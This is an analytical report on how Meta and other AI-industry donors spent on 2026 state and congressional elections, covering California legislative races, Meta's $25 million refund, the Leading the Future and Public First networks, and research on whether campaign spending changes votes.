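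*The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide* (Firstenberg, 2026) describes the committee's support for three Assembly candidates. The article comes from the Phoenix Project, a group critical of wealthy donors' influence in San Francisco politics. Andrae Gonzales, a Bakersfield city councilman, received more than $1.66 million in support, Mark Pulido of Cerritos more than $1.25 million, and Penaloza, of Santa Ana, more than $820,000. All three were local politicians with no background in the technology industry.

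Voters could rarely tell from the advertisements why technology companies cared about the races. One advertisement for Gonzales featured a union electrician, although the committee behind it was created to oppose union influence. Firstenberg found that the committee's messages avoided technology, and AI in particular. The ads named Meta and Google only in the donor list in the small print.

### Pulido's win in the 67th District

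The best evidence that this money changed a result comes from the 67th Assembly District, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. Wolffe (2026) reported in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* that Ada Briceño, a labour leader and former hotel worker, was confident in April of finishing in the top two. The California Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed her, and internal polls showed her solidly ahead of Pulido, her closest Democratic rival.

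Between 9 April and the primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million supporting Pulido and attacking Briceño. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire. Pulido's own campaign spent another $600,000. Two card rooms, as California calls its small casinos, spent $500,000 supporting Briceño, so outside spending favored Pulido by about 18 to 1.

Pulido and a Republican, Paulo Morales, advanced, and Briceño was eliminated. This made the general election much easier for Pulido, because the district's many Democrats no longer had a more progressive candidate. He won in November.

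Briceño told Wolffe that the spending was "absolutely" to blame for her defeat. She has an obvious interest in that explanation, and a campaign's internal polls are often optimistic. But the money had a better chance of working here than in most races, because the two leading Democrats were not well known, voters could not use party labels to choose between them, and the spending was very one-sided.

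Meta's share of the credit is small. CalMatters' *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California’s Legislature* (2026), an opinion article by Crystal Zermeño of the advocacy group California Common Good, breaks down the spending. Grow California, a committee funded mainly by Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, spent $2.6 million supporting Pulido and $1.5 million attacking Briceño. California Leads and Airbnb each spent $1.2 million supporting Pulido. If Meta paid for half of California Leads' spending, it provided about 7% of the $9.2 million.

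### A closer fight in the 68th District

Penaloza's race was less one-sided. *Dismantling the Lies About Jessie Lopez*, published by the campaign of his Democratic opponent, counted $427,844 in spending by California Leads as of 4 May. Firstenberg's later figure of more than $820,000 suggests that the committee nearly doubled its spending in the last weeks before the primary. Oil companies and landlords also spent heavily against Lopez, a Santa Ana city councilmember. Grow California spent more than $1.1 million on advertising against her.

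But Lopez had substantial support from unions. The top contributors to one committee supporting her, sponsored by the service employees' union's state council, gave $2.455 million. Firstenberg reported that she finished fewer than 1,000 votes behind. With a margin that small, almost any large spending could have changed the order of finish, and the unions' money may have kept her close.

Lopez and Penaloza probably faced each other again in November. The FPPC's list for that election includes both of them but leaves out Steyer and Mahan, who lost in June. The list also shows a $100,000 contribution from California Leads to a business coalition formed to support Penaloza.

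### Brin, Larsen and other technology donors

News stories often added Meta's money to that of other technology donors, who had different aims. Larsen and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, were mainly trying to stop a one-time 5% tax on billionaires. A health care workers' union had proposed the tax, which reached the November ballot as Proposition 40.

| Committee | Main donors | What it supported or opposed in 2026 | Amount |
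|---|---|---|---|
| META California | Meta | Becerra and the housing bond | About $1.8 million known |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | Business-friendly Democrats for the legislature | $17 million |
| Grow California | Larsen and Draper | Business-friendly Democrats for the legislature | $24 million |
| Building a Better California | Brin and other technology investors | Ballot measures, including opposition to the billionaire tax | $158.5 million against Proposition 40 alone |

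Building a Better California spent nearly eight times META California's budget to defeat that measure. Google's money for California Leads was also separate from Brin's personal spending, although he remains closely associated with the company. Larsen gave about $2.1 million to committees supporting Ben Allen for insurance commissioner, a race in which Meta has no known involvement.

The donors also differed over the governor's race. The Washington Examiner reported that Brin and Larsen each gave to both Mahan and Hilton. Meta supported Becerra, who beat the two of them in June.

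### Did the industry's money fail in June?

Two days after the primary, while officials were still counting ballots, *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged* (Smith, 2026) declared large technology companies the clear losers. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, was more cautious. It said most of the industry's preferred candidates had fallen short and took this as a sign of growing hostility to technology companies, but it also said some technology-funded committees had won notable victories.

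Mahan's defeat is the best support for Smith's view. His campaign raised more than $13 million and outside committees raised over $21 million for him, but he finished sixth with less than 4% of the vote. Ethan Agarwal, a technology founder who challenged Congressman Ro Khanna, came fourth in that race. Both candidates were closely identified with Silicon Valley and opposed the billionaire tax.

In the legislative races, by contrast, 11 of the 12 candidates supported by California Leads or Grow California advanced to November, according to Firstenberg. That 92% rate matches the rate for Meta's candidates in the Texas primaries. The California record is more impressive, though, because the Texas candidates were mostly incumbents, while several California races were real contests between Democrats.

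Smith was therefore right about the industry's favourite for governor but wrong about the industry as a whole, especially Meta. Meta's candidate for governor finished first, and the committee it funded with Google did well. Neither Firstenberg nor the Washington Examiner names Meta among Mahan's donors.

As in Texas, money had more effect in legislative districts than in a statewide race. Voters had already heard a lot about the leading candidates for governor, and Steyer spent so much of his own fortune that even $34 million did not stand out. The legislative committees also chose established local politicians and let them talk about housing and schools.

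### The November results

At least nine business-backed Democrats won seats in November, after Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on legislative races. Wolffe reported that nearly all the candidates favoured by the new technology-funded committees won, despite voters' widespread distrust of AI and billionaires. California Leads and Grow California together provided 30% of independent spending on legislative races.

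Outside groups had spent more than $128 million on legislative races by 29 October, according to Johnson and Kimelman, up from $74.2 million in 2022. Technology interests had provided at least a fifth of the contributions to those groups.

The November victories are weaker evidence of the money's influence than the June results. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) cited political analysts who said the committees had mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe districts. In those districts, a Democrat who faces only a Republican wins mainly because of party affiliation.

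KQED also described a race that the technology donors lost. Jackie Elward, a progressive city councilmember from Rohnert Park, north of San Francisco, won the 12th Assembly District even though a committee funded by two billionaires had spent nearly $4 million on her Democratic opponent. That money was probably Grow California's, not Meta's. Unions supported Elward, and she made the outside money a central issue. Her win suggests that Briceño's defeat was not inevitable, though Elward had stronger financial help than Briceño, including at least $1.575 million given to a committee formed to support her.

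The new legislators take office on 7 December, so they have not yet voted on any AI bill. The nine members will hold only 7.5% of the legislature's 120 seats. They could decide a close vote or weaken a bill in committee, but they could not have stopped bills that passed by wide margins. Their supporters also included Airbnb, Uber and other businesses whose interests often have nothing to do with AI.

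As with Fairshake, the spending may also influence politicians it never targeted. Early in 2026, before most of the advertising began, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, a Democrat who has written bills to regulate social media, said the prospect of this spending terrified him. He predicted that within three years it would change the legislature for a generation. He was still willing to say so publicly, at an event hosted by children's safety advocates, where he urged his colleagues to be alarmed too.

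## Other states, the $25 million returned to Meta and the November election

Meta's committees may have entered races outside Texas, Illinois and California, but none is known. As late as October 2026 the Times gave only a general description of the states where they had spent. According to Anastasakos, who relayed its story, Meta had backed Democrats and Republicans in the primaries, particularly in states considering data centre moratoriums or AI laws. Texas, Illinois and California all fit that description, so it is not evidence of spending in a fourth state.

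### The search for a fourth state

Jenkins reported in August that, by the Tech Oversight Project's count, AI money in state races had gone largely to Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas. Jenkins connected Meta only with California, Illinois and Texas.

Donors other than Meta funded some of the activity in other states. In Florida, Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds for governor, and Public First also ran advertisements for him. Leading the Future also endorsed Republican legislative candidates in Georgia. Bloomberg Government's *DraftKings, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz Flood Cash to State Races* (2026) opens with an Alabama state Senate race where the money came from sports betting. A group funded by DraftKings and FanDuel spent more than $2.2 million on advertisements against Rusty Glover, a Republican who opposes gambling,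 in a district with fewer than 150,000 residents.

The Tech Oversight Project's total of more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, also does not imply that Meta spent money in other states. If California Leads had spent its opening $10 million by August, that and the roughly $3 million Meta's own committees had spent in the three known states would make up most of the total.

Tax records indicate that Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow could have spent at most about $260,000 in other states by the end of March 2026, even if they had no running costs. ProPublica's latest figures for Forge the Future run to 31 March and exceed its known spending on Texas candidates by about $130,000. The figures for Making Our Tomorrow run to the same date and exceed the spending in its Illinois filings by about $133,000. Those filings stop on 9 March, so some of the difference probably paid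 for the last week before the Illinois primary.

Much less is recorded about the period after March. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), an anonymous tracker, put Meta's spending through the two committees at $1.6 million by 6 March, a tenth of all the AI-linked spending it had found. But its state records came only from Texas and Illinois, and it called its figures "a floor, not a ceiling". Tech Oversight Project's *Elections 2026* (2026) warns that its advertising library cannot include every digital advertisement. This is a serious gap for a committee like Forge the Future, which relied on digital advertising, mail and phone calls.

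Money can also reach a race under another committee's name. South Dakota lets political committees take unlimited contributions from each other, according to News From The States' *Legislative primaries attract millions in spending as Republican factions fight for control*. News coverage can also miss a state. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story updated in July, mentioned Meta's super PACs in Texas and California but not the one in Illinois. State election records would be the best place to look for further races.

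### The refunds

The American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million to Meta in two refunds in July and August 2026, and META California returned another $3 million in August. The New York Times revealed the refunds on 16 October, 18 days before the election. Anastasakos reported that a Meta spokesperson told the paper the refunds were part of "adjustments" and declined to answer further questions.

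The delay was probably due to the filing deadline. Political groups that report quarterly to the IRS had until 15 October to disclose what they did between July and September, and the Times published its story the next day. Until then, journalists had no reason to doubt the original budget. In mid-August, at least two weeks after the first refund, Jenkins still reported that Meta's committees were prepared to spend $65 million.

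The national committee returned 49% of the money Meta had given it, and the California committee returned 15%. Meta hardly needed the cash. The committees could have kept it for later races, so the approaching election did not force them to return it. But Meta could use the returned money for anything, including another donation to the same committees.

### Where the $65 million went

Filings and news reports explain only a small part of what was left after the refunds.

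| | National committee and its party committees | META California | Total | Date of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received from Meta | $45 million | $20 million | $65 million | Filings to the end of 2025 |
| Returned to Meta | $22 million | $3 million | $25 million | Refunds in July and August 2026, reported on 16 October |
| Left after refunds | $23 million | $17 million | $40 million | |
| Known costs in 2025 | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $0.6 million | Filings to the end of 2025 |
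| Known spending in 2026 | $2.1 million | $1.8 million | $3.9 million | IRS reports to 31 March; Times report of 16 October; California list from November |
| No publicly known use | $20.6 million | $14.9 million | $35.5 million | |

About $3 million of the known spending, less than 5% of the original $65 million, supported particular candidates. Meta's committees spent about $1.23 million on candidates in Texas, where the filing runs to the end of February, and $561,032 in Illinois between 18 February and 9 March. The other $1.2 million supported Becerra in California.

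Some or all of the $35.5 million with no known use may have been spent. The two party committees together had about $3.4 million at the end of March and could have spent it in the following seven months. After the refunds, the national committee would have had about $17.2 million if it made no further payments. META California accounted for the remaining $14.9 million.

Meta's committees therefore spent between $4.5 million and $40 million in all, and probably much closer to the lower figure. Forge the Future spent an average of about $100,000 on each of its Texas candidates. At that rate, the national committee's $17.2 million would have paid for about 170 more candidates, and local reporters would probably have noticed many of them. The committee could have spent some of the money less visibly on polling and consultants.

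These figures assume that the party committees' $5.5 million came from the national committee's $45 million, as the Times reported. If Meta paid the party committees directly, as the Texas filing examined by Waltens suggests, the amount with no known use would be $41 million.

### Little visible spending in November

The only known payment from the $65 million towards a November contest is the $602,000 that META California gave to the housing bond campaign. Its money for Becerra appears to have arrived before the June primary. Forge the Future supported eight Texas House members in March but is not known to have helped them again before they faced a Democratic wave in November.

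Outside the $65 million, Meta was more active through California Leads, which was still supporting Democrats for the legislature in the autumn.

Like Meta, other AI donors spent much less on the general election than on the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two largest AI networks had spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. These figures cover only congressional races, so they don't directly measure spending by Meta's committees.

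### Why Meta may have taken the money back

Meta has not explained the refunds beyond calling them "adjustments", but the primary results may have disappointed the company. Three of its four candidates in Illinois lost, as did the candidate it spent the most on in Texas. The national committee, which paid for those campaigns, returned a much larger share of its money than META California, whose candidate for governor finished first in June. Katie Harbath, a consultant who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told WYSU that AI-connected groups' spending was "a real experiment" in whether money could sway races as the companies wanted.

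Meta knew the Texas and Illinois results by mid-March, but the first refund didn't come until July. At least ten of its 12 Texas candidates had won their primaries, and it had spent only a small part of its budget on the candidates who lost. If Meta thought its consultants had chosen the wrong races, it could have replaced the consultants and left the money where it was.

Public hostility to data centres fits the timing better. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) cited a Gallup poll in which 7 in 10 Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. It also reported that Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican nominee for governor of Ohio, had called in early August for data centre legislation and for a moratorium until it passed. On 20 August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates in both parties rushing to distance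 themselves from projects their leaders had courted.

The anger also showed in campaign advertising. MPR News (2026) reported in September that more than half of Republican spending on advertisements mentioning data centres had been in Georgia. A Republican operative said the most popular position was to allow data centres if they paid for their own energy. The Democratic Governors Association said it was including the subject in its advertising because of concern about utility costs. Meta was looking for candidates who would "embrace AI development", but by late summer fewer politicians wanted to be described that way.

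Meta's support could also hurt the candidates it was meant to help, as Demi Palecek's attacks on Adam Braun in Chicago had shown. Speaking about the industry in general, Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

The concern lasted until the election. *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article published by In These Times and written by two organisers who had campaigned against technology companies' influence, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56% of voters called data centres a key issue in their vote for Congress. The poll came too late to explain refunds made in the summer, but it suggests Meta would have been right to worry.

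The main evidence against this explanation is that California Leads raised more money after its launch and was still spending in the autumn. Fear of a backlash evidently did not drive Meta out of state politics, but it may have made the company more cautious about committees closely tied to its name, such as the one registered in Texas as "Forge the Future Project with Meta".

Hope of a federal law is a weaker explanation for the refunds. If Meta had expected Congress to override state AI laws, it would have had less reason to help elect state legislators. The FRONTIER Act reached the House around the time of the refunds, but it would have overridden only a narrow set of state laws and would not have settled the local disputes over data centres. Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, told WYSU that there seemed to be "little energy" for writing federal standards before the midterms.

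In September, Zuckerberg and other technology leaders also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI safeguards that cannot override state law. Because the accord came after the refunds, it could explain them only if Meta had known about it months earlier and expected it to weaken the states' case for regulation.

The committees may have had few races left that suited their strategy. By July, Texas, Illinois and California had held their primaries. A company that wants allies in both parties can support friendly candidates in each party's primaries. In November it usually has to help one party beat the other, which risks angering the losing side for little benefit. A shortage of suitable races would also explain why the national committee returned more than META California, which still had a governor's race and ballot measures ahead.

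A shortage of suitable races can explain why money was left over, but not why Meta set aside so much, since it knew the election calendar when it gave the national committee $45 million. Some primaries were also still to come when the refunds began, including Florida's on 18 August.

Part of the reason may be that a large budget can influence politicians before anyone spends it. Molly White told WYSU that a major purpose of AI super PACs was "sending a message to other candidates" who might take a position on regulation. Meta may have wanted enough money in reserve to make state politicians hesitate, then decided in the summer that it needed less.

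The most likely explanation for the refunds is that there were few suitable races and hostility to data centres was growing. Together, these fit the dates and the larger refund from the national committee. Disappointment over the spring primaries probably played a smaller part.

### Money for 2027 and 2028

Any money still in the committees can go towards later elections. Meta refused to answer more questions in October, so it was unclear whether it would use the committees again in 2027 or 2028. Virginia would be an obvious place to use them because it elects both chambers of its legislature in 2027 and, according to Lee, is the only state with more data centre sites operating or in development than Texas.

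The committees' next year-end reports to the IRS are due by 31 January 2027. They should show how much the national and party committees spent late in the campaign, though identifying the candidates they supported may still require state records.

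## Other AI-funded networks and what election spending can do

Public records show that Meta's committees spent about $3 million on candidates. Other AI donors spent far more, mostly on Congress. Tech Influence Watch counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of that came from Leading the Future and Public First, two networks that disagree about regulation.

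### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants Congress to pass light national rules on AI that override state laws. Its largest donors are Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which is an investor in OpenAI. The network has a super PAC for each party, American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats. It also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not have to name its donors.

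The network announced in the spring that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. But Tech Influence Watch found that the network's three super PACs had raised only $75.8 million by early July. The larger figure may include the nonprofit's money and unpaid pledges.

Public First began a few months later as a counterweight. Two former congressmen, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million. Jenkins reported that the nonprofit has received $40 million from Anthropic and $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. A restricted gift can still help a group spend more of its other money on elections.

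*The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a report by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms.

| | Meta's committees | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, at least $50 million; Brockman and his wife, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit |
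| Money | $65 million, of which Meta took back $25 million | More than $140 million by its own count | $80 million by its own count |
| Known spending on races | About $3 million | $24.7 million by early July; about $10 million on the general election | Nearly $28 million by late June, including smaller allied groups |
| Level of government | State | Mostly Congress, with some state races | Mostly Congress, with some state races |
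| Republican and Democratic arms | Forge the Future; Making Our Tomorrow | American Mission; Think Big | Defending Our Values; Jobs and Democracy |
| Attacks on candidates | None known | About a third of spending by early July, all against Democrats | Some, against candidates of both parties |
| Aim | State politicians who "embrace AI development" | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no federal override without them |

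The networks concentrated on Congress because only Congress can override state AI laws, so both supporters and opponents of an override needed allies there. Meta, by contrast, was trying to influence the people who would write state laws if Congress did nothing.

Jenkins reported that Leading the Future endorsed 18 Republican state legislative candidates in eight states and spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas.

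The advertisements from all three efforts seldom mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune described one in which American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican running for an open congressional seat, a "MAGA warrior". The ad mentioned technology only in saying that he supported investment in Texas to "defeat China". American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on Gober's behalf, and he won the nomination. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the newspaper that the committees' strategy was to elect "kindred spirits", not to change candidates' minds.

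Leading the Future was less open than its rivals about which firms it paid. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint in May, alleging that this broke federal disclosure rules, but the FEC had too few members to act on the complaint. The network has said its tactics are legal.

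### The fight over Alex Bores

The networks' most expensive fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former employee of the data company Palantir, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the largest AI developers. In October 2025 he entered the race to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th Congressional District. The district is heavily Democratic, so the primary would probably decide who took the seat.

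Leading the Future attacked Bores early, warning in one advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. By 19 February the network had spent $1.1 million against him. Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

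By the primary on 23 June, the two networks had spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $8 million of this. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total because it includes spending by other groups that supported Bores, such as one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. On that count, his supporters outspent Leading the Future by $19 million to $8 million.

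In the last ten days, Jobs and Democracy, Public First's Democratic arm, bought television time, digital and newspaper advertisements, billboards and a billboard truck, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Recent expenditures*.

Bores is best known for regulating AI, but his rivals used this support against him. Fortune (2026) reported that Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, suggested at a debate in early June that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies behind his campaign.

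Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came a close second. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He promised to protect children, jobs and the environment.

Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, but its money may not have caused his defeat. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him. One commentator in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Leading the Future had not celebrated the result and thought the network knew it was not responsible. The attacks could have lowered Bores's vote share by a few points, which would matter in a close race, but his supporters' larger spending could have raised it by as much. The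 result alone does not show how much each side's spending mattered.

The result did little for Leading the Future's policy aims, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and pledged to pursue much the same agenda. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that such spending was partly a signal to other politicians. From this race, they could conclude that sponsoring an AI bill might bring $8 million of attacks, but also national attention and $19 million of support. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...".

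Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate, and Axios reported in June that he had won. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

### Illinois and the other congressional primaries

AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent almost $20 million on the March congressional primaries in Illinois and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026). But most of that was cryptocurrency money. Fairshake alone spent more than $13 million opposing three candidates. Two of them won, including Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton, who won the nomination for Senate.

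The two AI networks opposed each other in one Illinois race. Think Big spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013, and Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million against him. Donna Miller, a county commissioner, won. Public First can take only part of the credit for her win, because Jackson's conviction was a weakness and Fairshake had spent more than $800,000 against another of Miller's rivals.

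Both networks did very well in the primaries overall. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported won their primaries. Two had yet to face voters, and only Jackson had lost. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores lost.

### The retreat in the autumn

The networks still had plenty of money after the main primaries. Leading the Future held $31 million in July, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the biggest spending might come later.

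Instead, both networks held back, which is why Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and reported having $34 million in the bank. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, about 31% of the $7.4 million went to competitive contests, all of it to one Senate race in South Carolina. Public First had spent $1.1 million, nearly all of it in the preceding few days.

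Leading the Future also lost an expected donation. It had said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give $50 million, half of it in 2026, but they never gave the second half. In June Brockman told OpenAI staff that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about the distraction the network had become, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman drops his second $25m gift* (2026). Ten days earlier OpenAI had said publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. In July some OpenAI employees said they would give more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC formed to oppose Leading the Future.

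The public learned of Brockman's decision on 30 September, about two weeks before the Times revealed Meta's refunds. Meta had begun taking its money back in July, so two of the industry's largest political donors pulled back within a few weeks of each other. Brockman was responding at least partly to criticism from his own staff, but there is no public sign that Meta faced the same pressure. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan noted.

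### The November results

The AI industry's preferred candidate lost the competitive general election race on which it spent the most. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, according to Stan. Other counts put the AI money behind her at $4.1 million or $4.5 million. President Trump had chosen her to fill the seat after her brother, Lindsey Graham, died. Silverman and Frank reported in *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock* that Andrews, a Democrat, beat her in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

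Andrews had run advertisements attacking Graham as "Data Center Darline". Graham ran about 10 points behind her own party's candidate for governor (Gioino, 2026, *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night*), so the national swing to Democrats can explain only part of the result. Something about Graham herself must have put voters off, which could have been data centres, the way she got the seat or her closeness to Trump. Andrews's advertisements combined these by presenting her as the president's puppet.

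In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. The PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But the cryptocurrency industry spent about $64 million of the losing money trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. AI groups spent much less on losing candidates. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan and $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine, who both lost.

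Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but it had spent $960,000 in the primary on Rhett Marques, a Republican who then lost a congressional race in Alabama. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either side of the AI dispute lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. A Democratic wave is a simpler explanation for these losses, because if voters had mainly been punishing opposition to AI rules, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's.

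Public First had more success in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman who lost to Manny Rutinel. In North Carolina, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a Republican whom Leading the Future had helped in her primary, and she also lost.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were "boosters" in the magazine's AI policy ratings of every member of Congress. It concludes that boosters were the most likely to lose, but that follows only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats, and Newsweek does not give that figure. Republicans on average leaned towards the booster side on data centres, so any large group of defeated Republicans might include many boosters.

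### What voters thought of AI and data centres

Polls in 2026 found that Americans disliked AI, and disliked data centres near their homes even more. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and in a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten people opposed a local data centre.

It is less clear how much this affected their votes. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. Rogelberg reported in June that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th. Data centres may have mattered more because they are connected to electricity bills and water, which worry people who rarely think about AI policy.

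Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November, according to Stan. This is the clearest evidence on the issue because people voted directly on data centres, whereas in an election for Congress they also weigh party, the president and the cost of living. But the measures were not a random sample of the country, since places where people were already angry about a project were more likely to hold such a vote.

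Candidates evidently thought the subject would help them. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about what the group calls tech accountability. More than four times as many Democratic campaigns as Republican ones used them. The group wants stricter rules for technology companies and presents the count as proof of a winning message. Its search terms included "big tech", "surveillance" and "online safety", so some of the advertisements had little to do with AI. It counted a race even if it found only one such advertisement. But it could not search every station or streaming service, so it probably missed some races.

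Estimates of spending on this message vary widely. The Tech Oversight Project cites about $60 million for advertisements on AI and tech accountability, while Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million against data centres alone.

The industry's support could hurt the candidates who receive it. In a Data for Progress poll of over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had backed, according to Bot Mutiny. Guardrails Alliance, a rival of Leading the Future, commissioned the poll. Voters may not know about the backing, though. Committees' names rarely reveal their donors, so an opponent has to spend time and money explaining the connection.

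### Why win rates mislead

Political committees often advertise the share of their candidates who won. This figure mostly measures how well a committee predicts elections. Suppose a donor gives to 90 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and to ten who each have a 40% chance. About 90 of the 100 will win even if the money has no effect.

Fairshake claims to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), the network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half its money went to losing campaigns. Win totals are therefore weak evidence that spending changed results, including Leading the Future's 25 primary winners and Meta's 11 in Texas.

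A low success rate can also mislead, because donors often spend most when a favoured candidate is in trouble, which makes the money look harmful. Graham attracted millions partly because her seat was at risk. White's finding that most of the money in competitive races backed losers is good evidence against the industry's boasts, but Graham and the others might have lost by more without the money.

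A fairer test would compare the number of wins with the number expected without the money, which requires estimating each candidate's chances before the spending starts. *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (Levitt, 1994) made the comparison easier by studying House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, so their personal strengths stayed roughly the same while their spending changed. It found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

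### What experiments and later studies found

Field experiments deal with the problem more directly. A campaign randomly chooses which voters get a mailing, a phone call or a visit, and researchers later compare those voters' choices with the choices of voters who got nothing. Because the groups are assigned at random, the candidate's strength cannot explain a difference between them.

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 experiments on campaign contact and ran nine more. Their best estimate of the average effect on how people voted in general elections was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes changed opinions, but the effect faded. Campaigns also had some success when they faced an opponent with unusually unpopular positions and worked hard to find the voters who might care.

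Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, probably because of how voters use party labels. In November, a Republican voter who knows nothing else about two candidates can still choose the Republican, but in a primary that voter needs another basis for choosing, which a mailing may provide. Nearly all of Meta's known spending on candidates came before primaries, where it had the best chance of working. The review offers less evidence about television and online advertising because few of the experiments tested them.

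Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) filled much of that gap in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, which covers elections from 2000 to 2018. One of their methods was to compare neighbouring counties in different television markets, where people tend to be similar but see different numbers of political advertisements. The study found that advertising changed votes, and that the effect was much larger in races for lower offices, such as state treasurer, than in presidential races. Advertising worked mainly by persuading voters, with little sign that it brought more of a candidate's supporters to the polls.

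Money also helps campaigns find out which advertisements work. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) analysed tests of 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Some were more persuasive than others, but common theories were poor predictors of which ones. A rich committee can test many versions and pay to show the best one widely, an advantage beyond buying more airtime.

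The study closest to Meta's case is *The Business of American Democracy*, by Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), which examined state House elections. The 2010 *Citizens United* ruling ended bans on independent election spending by companies, unions or both in roughly half the states. The economists compared the change in Republicans' chances in these states with the change in states that had never had a ban. This removes any national swing that affected both groups equally, including the Republican wave of 2010. Republicans' probability of winning a state House seat rose by about four percentage points more where the ruling had ended a ban, and by ten points or more in several states.

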